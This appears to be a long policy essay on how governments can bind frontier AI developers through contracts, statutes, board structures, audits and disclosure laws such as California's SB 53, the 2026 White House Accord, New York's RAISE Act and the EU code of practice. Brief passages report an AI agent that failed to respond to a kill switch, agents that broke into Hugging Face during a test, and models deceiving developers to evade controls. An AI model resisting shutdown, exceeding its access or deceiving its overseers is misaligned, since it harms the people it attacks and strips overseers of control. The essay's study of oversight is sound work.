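Suppose a developer signs a contract to give outside testers 60 days with each new model, then announces that it will release one after only 10. A judge can order it to wait, fine it for every day it disobeys, and eventually jail officers who defy the order. Nobody can do this to a state that breaks a treaty. The International Court of Justice hears cases only against states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police. Other states can retaliate or withhold something the state wants, which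 may work, but they have to be willing to accept the losses this causes them.

A state stays in one place, and a treaty normally continues to bind it after its government changes. A company can lawfully escape an agreement in several ways, including by selling its assets. When two companies merge, the combined company generally takes over the contracts of both, but a buyer of assets generally takes on only the obligations it agrees to. A developer's most valuable assets may be its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A buyer with enough computers could run them without employing any of the directors who made the original promise. An agreement should therefore forbid the developer to transfer the weights unless the recipient accepts the same duties.

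When a company reincorporates elsewhere, its contracts usually remain in force, but the law that governs its directors can change, as it did when SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas. A government that relied on a duty under Delaware company law would lose that protection after such a move, but it would keep a right written into a contract with the company or into a federal statute that applies wherever the company is incorporated.

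Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much harm the company does. The same rule ordinarily protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts. A government that signed with a thinly funded subsidiary could win an enormous judgment and collect almost nothing, so it needs the parent's signature or guarantee. Even a rich parent can pay only up to what it is worth. The threat of damages beyond that amount gives its owners no further reason to be careful, which is a serious defect if the harm is a catastrophe.

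A testing requirement in a statute is also more likely than one in a contract to remain enforceable if the developer goes bankrupt. In an American bankruptcy, a company can usually reject a contract that both sides still have to perform, leaving the other side with a claim for money that may be paid only in part. Regulators can continue to enforce safety law against the bankrupt company, although they must generally claim alongside other creditors to collect fines.

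### Why a good record is not enough

A commitment is credible if the other side has reason to expect that the promiser will still want to keep it, or will have to, when the time comes. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) describe two ways a ruler can make a commitment credible. The ruler can build a record of responsible behaviour or accept rules that leave no room for breaking the promise. They write that there are very few historical examples of rulers who succeeded by record alone, because money troubles eventually drove rulers to break their agreements.

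A party with a record of keeping its promises may still break one if it becomes less patient. Let *G* be the one-time gain from breaking a promise, and *V* the yearly value, starting next year, of the relationship that the breach would end. If the party values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, the relationship is worth *dV*/(1 − *d*) to it today, and the party does better by keeping the promise only if this exceeds *G*. With *V* = 1 and *G* = 5, a fall in *d* from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the relationship's value from 9 to 4, so the party breaks a promise it would have kept.

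According to North and Weingast, kings at war valued immediate money over future loans because they might not survive. A developer that expects a rival to overtake it within months is in a similar position, and its conduct in calmer years is weak evidence of what it will do then. A relationship with a lender or supplier can also lose its value when an alternative appears. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants could lend to him on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France seized that of the Templars in similar circumstances. By the same reasoning, a government might treat its only supplier of advanced AI well until a second supplier appeared.

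Lenders had little reason to rely on the promises of England's Stuart kings. In 1604–5 the Crown took a forced loan of £111,891, nominally for one year, and still owed more than £20,000 of it at the end of 1609. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years. North and Weingast take this as evidence that lenders now trusted the state. England also needed to borrow more because it was fighting an expensive war for most of that period, but the Stuarts had needed money too and could not raise it at rates they were willing to pay.

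*Credible commitment in early modern Europe* (Stasavage, 2002) argues that extra veto points can make a government's promises more credible, but that the effect depends on how partisan interests are distributed in the society. A veto over repudiating a debt protects lenders only if whoever holds it wants them repaid.

The same caution applies to company charters. Anthropic's board and its founders must both agree to change the charter, so either could formally block the removal of a safety promise written there. The promise would be credible under pressure only if at least one of them still wanted it when keeping it hurt the business. If the founders and the trust's directors all came to believe that slowing down would give the lead to a more reckless rival, they could remove the promise together.

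### The people behind the chief executive

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, describes international bargaining as a game at two tables. A national leader negotiates with foreign counterparts at one (Level I) and with the people at home whose agreement the leader needs at the other (Level II). A side's "win-set" is the set of deals that its people at home would accept. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

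The idea carries over to a company if the board and the investors take the legislature's place. Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision, formal or informal, that a deal needs to take effect. Ratification fails, for example, if trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund. A developer's staff, a controlling holder or a supplier of computing power can likewise refuse to cooperate with an agreement that the developer's chief executive has signed.

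Suppose a government wants outside testers to examine each model before release, and its legislature will accept no testing period shorter than 30 days. The developer's chief executive wants the shortest delay possible, but the board would accept up to 90 days. Both bodies would approve any period from 30 to 90 days. If large investors complain and the board lowers its limit to 45 days, the range shrinks to between 30 and 45, which favours the company. If the board lowers its limit to 20, no deal is possible. A negotiator whose own side will accept little can thus win better terms or lose the agreement. Thomas Schelling described the advantage in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a passage Putnam quotes, which attributes a negotiator's power to "a manifest inability to make concessions".

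A founder who controls the company is easier to press. Elon Musk can hardly claim that SpaceX's shareholders would never let him accept a term, since he controls their vote. For the same reason, he can deliver what he promises, at least as long as he wants to. Dario Amodei can say that he needs the support of other founders and a majority of directors. That may well be true, but a shrewd chief executive would also say it to gain an advantage in the talks. An official can check part of the claim against the charter, and can ask the board to state its limits before the talks begin.

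Putnam also distinguishes two ways of breaking an agreement. In voluntary defection, a party breaks its word because it benefits from doing so. In involuntary defection, the negotiator cannot deliver because the people at home refuse. Penalties can deter a developer from breaking an agreement for gain, but they won't help if the chief executive never had the board's support. The remedy is for the board to pass a resolution, and where necessary for shareholders to vote, before the agreement takes effect. A resolution on file also makes it harder for negotiators to pass off voluntary defection as involuntary.

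A divided board may be easier to deal with than a united one, because more of the possible agreements can win a majority. In an example adapted from Putnam, a government can offer a developer either permanent auditors or a licence. Holders of 45% of the votes would accept auditors but prefer no deal to a licence. Another 45% would accept a licence but prefer no deal to auditors. The remaining 10% would take either over no deal. Each offer would then pass with 55% if the only alternative were no deal. If the holders of 90% accepted auditors and rejected a licence, only auditors could pass.

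Reputation can hold an agreement together even when nothing else protects it. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and President Carter agreed to lift controls on American oil prices. Germany and Japan acted more than six months before Carter did, so he could have kept their concessions and given nothing in return. He kept his word because breaking it would have done him too much political and diplomatic harm. A developer's chief executive who will need the same officials next year has some of the same reasons to keep a promise. But no government's survival was in doubt at Bonn, and the kings in North and Weingast's study broke their promises when their own survival was in doubt.

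### A government's promise and the next government's law

A government can bind a company by passing a law, which the company cannot repeal. It has much more trouble binding itself, because later lawmakers can change the law. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that one Parliament cannot bind a later one, since that would make the earlier Parliament superior to the later one.

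American law is less absolute. The leading modern case on government promises about regulation is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), which arose from the collapse of hundreds of savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in the 1980s. The federal agency that insured their deposits could not afford to close all the failed ones, and by 1988 it was insolvent by more than $50 billion. So it encouraged healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over failing ones, and offered them favourable accounting treatment in return.

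In a simplified example of the offer, a healthy thrift might take over one with debts of $100 million and assets of $80 million. Regulators let it record the missing $20 million as an asset called "supervisory goodwill" and count it towards the capital that the law required it to hold. Congress forbade this in 1989, and three thrifts that had made such deals no longer had enough capital. Regulators seized and liquidated two of them, the third survived by raising private money, and all three sued.

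Seven of the nine justices agreed that the government owed damages, but they disagreed about why. Justice Souter's lead opinion held that Congress was free to change the law but that the agencies had promised, in effect, to bear the cost if it did. The government had relied on the "unmistakability" doctrine, under which courts will not read a contract as surrendering a sovereign power unless it does so in unmistakable terms. Souter thought the doctrine did not apply, because the thrifts wanted money and not an exemption from the new rules. He contrasted them with a company that has a contractual promise of a tax exemption and sues to recover tax it has paid. Refunding the tax would have the same effect as exempting the company, so the doctrine would apply.

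The government also invoked the sovereign acts doctrine, which protects it as a contractor from liability for its "public and general" acts as a lawmaker. In the classic case, *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man bought silk from the army's Ordnance Department. Another federal body embargoed rail shipments of silk, the price fell before his silk arrived, and he recovered no damages for the delay. Souter would deny the government this defence where a law has the substantial effect of releasing it from its own contracts. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, so the test has less authority than the Court's judgment.

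The doctrine would distinguish two cases that might look alike to an AI developer. Suppose a federal agency promises a company early access to a government computing centre in return for stop authority on the company's safety committee. If Congress then halts all large training runs after an accident, the company probably has no claim for the delay, because the halt is general and affects the contract only incidentally. If Congress instead passes a statute whose main effect is to cancel the agency's access agreements, the company has a strong claim for damages. Either way, the company could not count on a court to give it the computing time, and money may be a poor substitute if it needed that time to keep up with its rivals.

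A state cannot bind itself to some promises. Mississippi chartered a company to run lotteries and outlawed lotteries a year later. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the charter did not protect the company from the new law, because a legislature cannot bargain away its police power, the general authority to protect public health, safety and morals. Other promises do bind a state. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Court stopped Georgia from taking back land that an earlier legislature had granted. The clause of the Constitution behind that ruling binds the states but not the federal government. The Court has said that the federal government has some power to bind later Congresses, but that the extent of this power is obscure.

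This asymmetry mostly benefits the public, because an official who wants a developer's cooperation today cannot sign away the power to stop that developer's models later. But it also makes official promises worth less, and a developer's lawyers will know it. Souter warned that letting the government escape its contracts too easily would damage its "credibility at the bargaining table" and raise the cost of its deals. A government that wants a lasting concession can deliver its own side early or agree in advance what it will pay if the law changes. The United States can make a promise to pay fairly credible because it has generally waived its immunity from suits over its contracts.

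### Bargains that weaken with time

Even without a change in the law, the two sides may need each other less over time. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain". Before a foreign company builds a mine, the host government needs its money and skill, so it offers generous terms. Once the mine is running, the company can't take it away, so the government can raise taxes or demand a new contract. The original terms no longer match the two sides' bargaining positions.

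A data centre gives its host government temporary leverage over the developer. Before construction, the developer can make several countries compete to offer cheap power and quick permits, but like a mine, the data centre cannot be moved once it is built. The developer can still copy the model weights to another country in hours, and its researchers can fly there. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a government that demands too much may lose the next round of investment.

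Either side can gain leverage over the other during a long agreement. If a tax office or an army organises its work around one developer's models, replacing them becomes expensive, and the developer can ask for more at the next renewal. The state may also use its position as a large customer to reopen terms it has already accepted, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. A long agreement should therefore set dates for renegotiation and specify which terms continue to apply in the meantime, particularly the safety duties.

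### Whether technology firms are sovereigns

Some writers think this comparison underrates the companies' power. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology firms exercise a form of sovereignty over a digital space that governments cannot fully control. They set rules for billions of users and enforce them without a court. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended the sitting president's accounts without an order from any public authority. A state that depends on such firms for its communications and its defence against hackers has to negotiate with them, regardless of its laws.

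*Outsourcing Empire* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) describes chartered "company-states" such as the English and Dutch East India Companies, which raised armies, made treaties and governed territory while they traded for profit. One argument from this precedent is that a frontier developer with technology that every state wants could also come to deserve to be treated as a party to treaties.

The East India Company governed a large part of India, yet its authority at home depended on a charter, and in 1858 Parliament transferred its Indian government to the Crown. Modern AI developers are far weaker, with no territory or lawful force of their own. Their shares, limited liability and ownership of the models exist because some state's law grants and protects them. North and Weingast observe that medieval and early modern rulers who lost their advantage in coercion soon lost power. No developer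 has had that advantage over the country where its directors live.

Bremmer is right that governments often need these firms and may hesitate to use powers they plainly have. This gives the firms leverage, but large banks and arms manufacturers have had leverage too without becoming sovereign. Treating a developer as sovereign would also concede too much at the start, because a state can usually withdraw from a treaty or ignore it, whereas a developer cannot withdraw from a statute. A government with jurisdiction over a developer should put the most important duties into law and use contracts for what the law cannot easily specify.

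A developer is more like a foreign power to a country where no developer has offices, data centres or many paying customers. The country's courts could rule against a developer and find nothing to seize. The country could still block the service if it was willing to go without the models, but influencing how a company trains them would probably require an agreement with a country whose courts the company cannot ignore.

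## The view that boards should bind themselves

The Trump administration would leave most safety duties with the companies' own boards instead of putting them into law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies rather than regulate them when the White House published its agreement with six technology companies in September 2026. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had already acted on a similar idea when they placed a charity and a trust, respectively, above their companies.

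People who hold this view point out that a developer's staff see a model's behaviour months before any official does. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that a law prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. For example, a 2023 rule on what chatbots may tell users about weapons would not have covered AI agents that break into other companies' computers, which became a main worry in 2026.

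A company can also act sooner than a regulator, which would first have to hear about the problem. OpenAI paused testing in September 2026 after an agent failed to respond to a "kill switch", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

The most interesting argument is that a board not yet under pressure can give up some of its future freedom, so that a later board cannot choose money over safety even if it wants to. The kings North and Weingast studied could not borrow on their good record alone, and a charter lets a company offer more than that. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) doubts that self-regulation is enough but credits the companies with building such structures before they had products to sell.

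### The Accord's four layers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the fullest statement of this view. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of "controls and audits".

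The original text had no deadlines. Officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Layer | What the company promises | What the text leaves open | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating controls | To monitor models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Which results oblige the company to stop | Process announced by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
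| Internal checking team | To check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Who can appoint and dismiss the team | Team formed by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess the controls | The auditor's qualifications, independence and methods, and whether anyone publishes the results | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | To receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed | Whether the committee can halt anything | Companies "will aim" for a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

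Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as a strength, because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing. The arrangement also lets a company replace a harsh auditor with a milder one the next year.

The fourth layer gives the committee a responsibility without a matching power. Suppose the auditor finds that a company's monitoring does not cover its most capable model. The committee must ensure that somebody fixes this, but nothing in the Accord lets the committee stop the model from running in the meantime.

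Mondaq notes that the Accord creates no penalties for a company that does none of this and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It is legally a voluntary commitment, though Trump called it "morally binding" and, as Business Standard reports, "almost like a constitution".

The Accord also has what Putnam would have called a ratification problem, because executives signed it but only a board can create a committee of directors. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg control their boards, so they can have one created, but they could also replace any director on it who became troublesome. Dario Amodei and Brockman would need their directors' agreement. Anthropic's safety and risk committee and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may already satisfy the fourth layer. If so, the Accord changes little at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that had gone furthest without it.

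### How safety frameworks bind management

Before the Accord, the developers' main promises were in their published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A framework defines levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to seriously help someone build a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company must have before it goes further with a model at that level. Managers write these thresholds before they know which product a threshold will delay. An engineer who wants to hold back a release can point to a rule instead of having to win an argument about that particular model.

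Caputo describes how this worked at OpenAI in 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass a case to the company's leaders and the board. The leaders chose what to do, and the board could overrule them. But the chief executive appointed the advisory group, whose members rotated every year and had no protection from dismissal. The board therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees for the information it needed to oversee the chief executive, and it might never hear of a danger that the group decided was not real.

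Caputo would borrow protections from independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The board would ratify appointments to the group, whose members would be protected from removal, and a separate fund would pay for their work. These changes would cost a company little. He accepts that they would slow decisions and that outside regulation would still be needed.

A framework also binds a board less firmly if it is easy to change. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Neither procedure required the consent of anyone outside the company's structure, so a board could in principle have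 lowered a threshold the day before a model crossed it. A board that wanted to prevent this could put the amendment procedure in the charter and require, say, 90 days' public notice of any change.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators roughly the same access to Anthropic as an employee, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Outside testers had usually seen only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage was too late to catch the incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Apollo, which wants to do this embedded work, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Evaluators who see only the model cannot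 check those procedures, including whether anyone is monitoring the model.

Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are better than what Anthropic first wanted. Days earlier, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

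SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, is also an evaluator. Anthropic pays it directly and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as one requirement for evaluators, which includes having no equity in the company. Accenture may meet the equity condition, but it could still lose Anthropic as a client. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with significant other business with a developer should evaluate that developer.

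OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November and presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that claim is plausible and calls the assessors credible partners, but finds that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. If he is right, OpenAI kept the weaker of its two promises and stopped mentioning the stronger one, which it could do because the Accord never defined what evaluators must be allowed to see.

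METR's influence at Anthropic comes from what it can publish. It has no known power to delay a release. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, though that would be embarrassing and investors would notice.

### Laws that can give a promise force

Some existing laws apply to companies' voluntary promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers, and the Cato Institute suggests that it could punish developers who don't keep to the Accord. It would first have to show that a company misled people, which is difficult when the company promised "robust" controls and nobody has defined the word. Cato also worries that an administration could use the Accord to punish a company it disliked, since no text limits the sanctions. The FTC's chairman helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI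 Responsibility Accord* (2026), so one official would both promote the Accord and enforce it.

Delaware's duty of oversight, often called the *Caremark* duty, applies to directors personally. The 1996 case that gave it that name followed a health-care company's agreement to pay about $250 million over improper payments to doctors. Directors breach the duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Delaware courts treat either failure as disloyalty, so a company's charter cannot shield directors from damages as it can for carelessness. However, shareholders must prove bad faith, and they seldom succeed.

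Shareholders have done better in court when the neglected risk was central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. A frontier developer depends on its models about as much as Blue Bell depended on ice cream, so a board that never discussed model safety would be in a similar position.

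But the duty mainly concerns breaches of law. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages, because misjudging a business risk is not bad faith. In 2022 it dismissed a suit against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach its customers. The shareholders had not shown that the company itself broke any law. A developer may also be able to abandon a voluntary promise without breaking any law.

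State legislation can close much of this gap. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaching the framework can break the law. Directors must try in good faith to keep the company within the law, so they can no longer treat the framework as optional, even though the company wrote it.

The stated purpose of a public benefit corporation is harder to enforce, since only shareholders with large enough holdings, alone or pooled, can sue over it. In a listed company they need $2 million in shares, which was about 24,100 shares at Anthropic's offer price of $83, so a few employees could qualify together. They might persuade a court to block a decision, but they would probably not win damages, because directors without a conflict of interest are generally protected when they balance competing interests poorly, unless the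 charter provides otherwise.

OpenAI's parent is a charity, and state attorneys general can act against directors who abandon a charity's purpose. No public official has a similar power to enforce the purpose of an ordinary benefit corporation such as Anthropic.

### When a committee ignores an audit report

The Accord's fourth layer might make directors easier to sue. Suppose an auditor reports in March that a company's monitoring misses a fifth of its AI agents. The committee notes the report in its minutes and does nothing. In June one of the unmonitored agents breaks into a hospital's network, and the company pays heavily. Shareholders can usually obtain such minutes, which would help to prove that the directors knew, the hardest part of an oversight claim.

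In *Clovis Oncology* (2019), the Court of Chancery allowed a claim against directors who had allegedly received and ignored reports that the company was overstating the results of a drug trial. So a committee that disregards the audit reports it receives is more exposed to liability than one that never received any, at least if the danger involves a breach of law. Refusing to receive reports doesn't protect directors from claims either, as Blue Bell's directors found.

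The added exposure is smaller than it looks, since a committee that discusses the report and orders an inadequate repair has probably acted in good faith. Because the claim belongs to the company, shareholders must also ordinarily show before suing that at least half of the directors could not fairly decide whether the company should sue. On Anthropic's board of seven, that means four directors, and the safety and risk committee has two. If only the committee received the report, the other five could probably decide the matter and decline to sue.

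A government that wants directors to fear an audit report should therefore ask for every director to receive it. Publishing the report has nearly the same effect, since a director could not easily claim to have missed a public METR report on their own company. Publication would also reduce the temptation to hire an auditor who writes mild reports. Even then, any damages from the shareholders' suit would go to the company, and the hospital would have to bring its own suit. SpaceX's directors are subject to Texas law, which since 2025 has let listed companies set a minimum holding of up to 3% of the stock for shareholders who sue on the company's behalf.

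### Tallarita's objection

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, thinks no arrangement of this kind can handle a catastrophic risk. He made the argument after Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, and Board Agenda summarised it that December. He argues that no unusual governance structure yet designed reliably contains the profit motive, and that directors who are independent of investors still need some reason to pursue the social goal. He also argues that if an AI system becomes uncontrollable, it will be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug".

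Part of this argument also applies to regulators, who would be too late as well if a system were already beyond control. The people best placed to act before then work at the company. Tallarita's point about motive is stronger. Because of limited liability, even a board that serves its shareholders perfectly will give too little weight to a disaster that mostly harms others.

He concedes that good company governance "can help in the transitional phase". Defenders of self-government can reply that internal structures exist now, while legislation takes years. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which announced an earlier round of pledges under President Biden, called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The Accord could also be a step toward binding rules. Crowell & Moring note that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress,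 shares many of the Accord's principles, and that several states have already passed laws on transparency and incident reports.

The reply depends on the law catching up, and voluntary promises can slow it down. According to Caputo, companies argued for self-regulation when they opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, and the governor vetoed it in 2024 partly because of such claims. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson has called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress propose mandatory ones. The official language has also weakened. In 2023 the White House wrote that managing AI would require new laws. Under the 2026 Accord, it "may make sense" to have such laws "over time". Meanwhile, LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes ten more principles that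 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others accepted in December.

Even a sincere board cannot solve the problem of competition alone. Fortune (2026) reports that experts think no single company can credibly slow down, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly and set standards together, but Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The Accord also would not bind a developer that never signed it.

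Some of the companies want an industry body to solve this. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed one that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea, modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokers' self-regulatory body. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the administration may allow the industry to create such an organisation. The brokers' body can fine and expel its members, but it has that power because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and a federal agency supervises it.

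## The view that the law should compel disclosure and audit

Supporters of compulsory disclosure would let the board make safety decisions but not choose what outsiders learn about them. They argue that nobody can hold a board to a promise without knowing whether the board has kept it. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises 30 days of testing before each release, and the company tests one model for only 12. If the company publishes nothing about its tests, no customer, investor or official has grounds to complain. If the law requires it to publish an honest account of them, a state attorney general can compare that account with the framework, and an engineer who knows the account is false has something specific to report.

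Developers already publish a good deal voluntarily, but the California Legislature found in *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

Disclosure also requires less of officials than prior approval does. To approve a model, a regulator has to decide how safe it must be while researchers still disagree about how to test for safety. Under a disclosure law, the company sets its own standard and explains it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the state's approach as structured transparency, which builds the evidence for later rules without freezing the technology. A company can also rewrite its framework in weeks when a new danger appears. An unnecessary report only wastes some staff time, which is less harmful than wrongly keeping a useful product off the market.

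### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Although it is a state law, it can reach much of the industry because so many AI companies are in California. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) noted at the signing that Bay Area companies had received more than half of the world's venture capital for AI start-ups in 2024.

The law covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million, so a rich parent company cannot avoid these duties by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

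A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects. Several concern governance, including how the company reviews risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, how it uses outside assessors, and what internal practices ensure that staff follow the framework. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore comply by writing that its chief executive decides alone after reading a two-page summary, which would be a poor arrangement but a public one.

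The developer must then follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty if it doesn't. This makes a voluntary commitment binding, but it also gives lawyers a reason to make the commitment vague, since a promise to "consider" delaying a release is hard to break. The framework is also easy to change. The company has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so a board could lower a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later.

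Much of the most useful information never reaches the public. The developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. It must normally report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from public records requests, and the office publishes only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

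The definition of an incident is narrow. Unless somebody has been hurt or the damage is enormous, the developer has to report an event only if a model deceives the developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The law's whistleblower section may contain the most important duty for boards. A large developer must let employees who work on these risks report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive that report. Receiving the reports makes it harder for directors to claim later, in a suit over Delaware's duty of oversight, that nobody warned them.

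### Audits in California and Illinois

According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of the bill would have required an independent audit every year from 2030, with a summary for the attorney general. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

California returned to audits in September 2026 with two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Before its enactment, the bill also had rules on confidentiality, whistleblowing and auditors who had recently worked for the company they were to audit, according to LegiList's *AB 1405*.

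SB 813 lets a state agency designate auditors as "independent verification organizations" based on their expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designation. The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026, a year before that deadline.

Under SB 813, a verifier may take payment from the company it assesses, provided the amount does not depend on the result. It must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, governance and funding, but it does not have to report what it found at a developer. The law improves the supply of competent auditors but does not require developers to hire them.

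Illinois's SB 315 fills part of this gap by requiring annual audits from 2028. Annual audits would work better for checking a company's procedures than its models, because a developer may release several models between audits. As with the Accord, the audits' value to a government will also depend on who can dismiss the auditor and whether every director reads the report.

### New York and the European Union

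New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework under both laws, but New York generally gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. They must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and disclose their significant owners.

This duty could help a government find out who makes a developer's decisions, but only if the office looks beyond economic ownership. At Anthropic, a list of the largest investors would include Amazon, which has no general vote, but could omit the Long-Term Benefit Trust and Founder LLC, which choose the directors. The office should ask every developer to name who can elect and remove its directors.

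The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more detailed rules on responsibility inside a company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing is optional, but the underlying AI Act is binding, so a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and the EU can ultimately restrict its model.

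Under the safety chapter, a signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that the process is adequate. For example, the board or another independent body might oversee the risk while executives manage it and internal or outside auditors check the process. The company must also give these people enough money, staff and access to information. These assignments come close to the map of authority that an official would want, though no such map can show whether directors would overrule a founder who controls their seats.

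Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. The model report must explain why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. The public receives only summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### What a stock market listing adds

None of the AI laws requires directors to sign a safety document the way American securities law requires them to sign a registration statement, the filing that contains a company's prospectus. The chief executive, the senior finance officers and a majority of the directors must sign that statement before the company can sell shares to the public.

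Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading registration statement without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. For example, a developer's prospectus might say that outsiders test every model before release when the company skipped the tests for its newest one. If the share price falls when this comes out, investors can sue the company and its directors. The directors can escape liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a personal reason to ask about the tests before they sign. After the listing, most claims over safety statements would require proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

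| Document | Who signs or answers for it | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 safety framework | The company; no named person | Anyone, through its website | All of it, except redactions |
| SB 53 report on a new model | The company; no named person | Anyone, through its website | Summaries of the risk assessments and their results |
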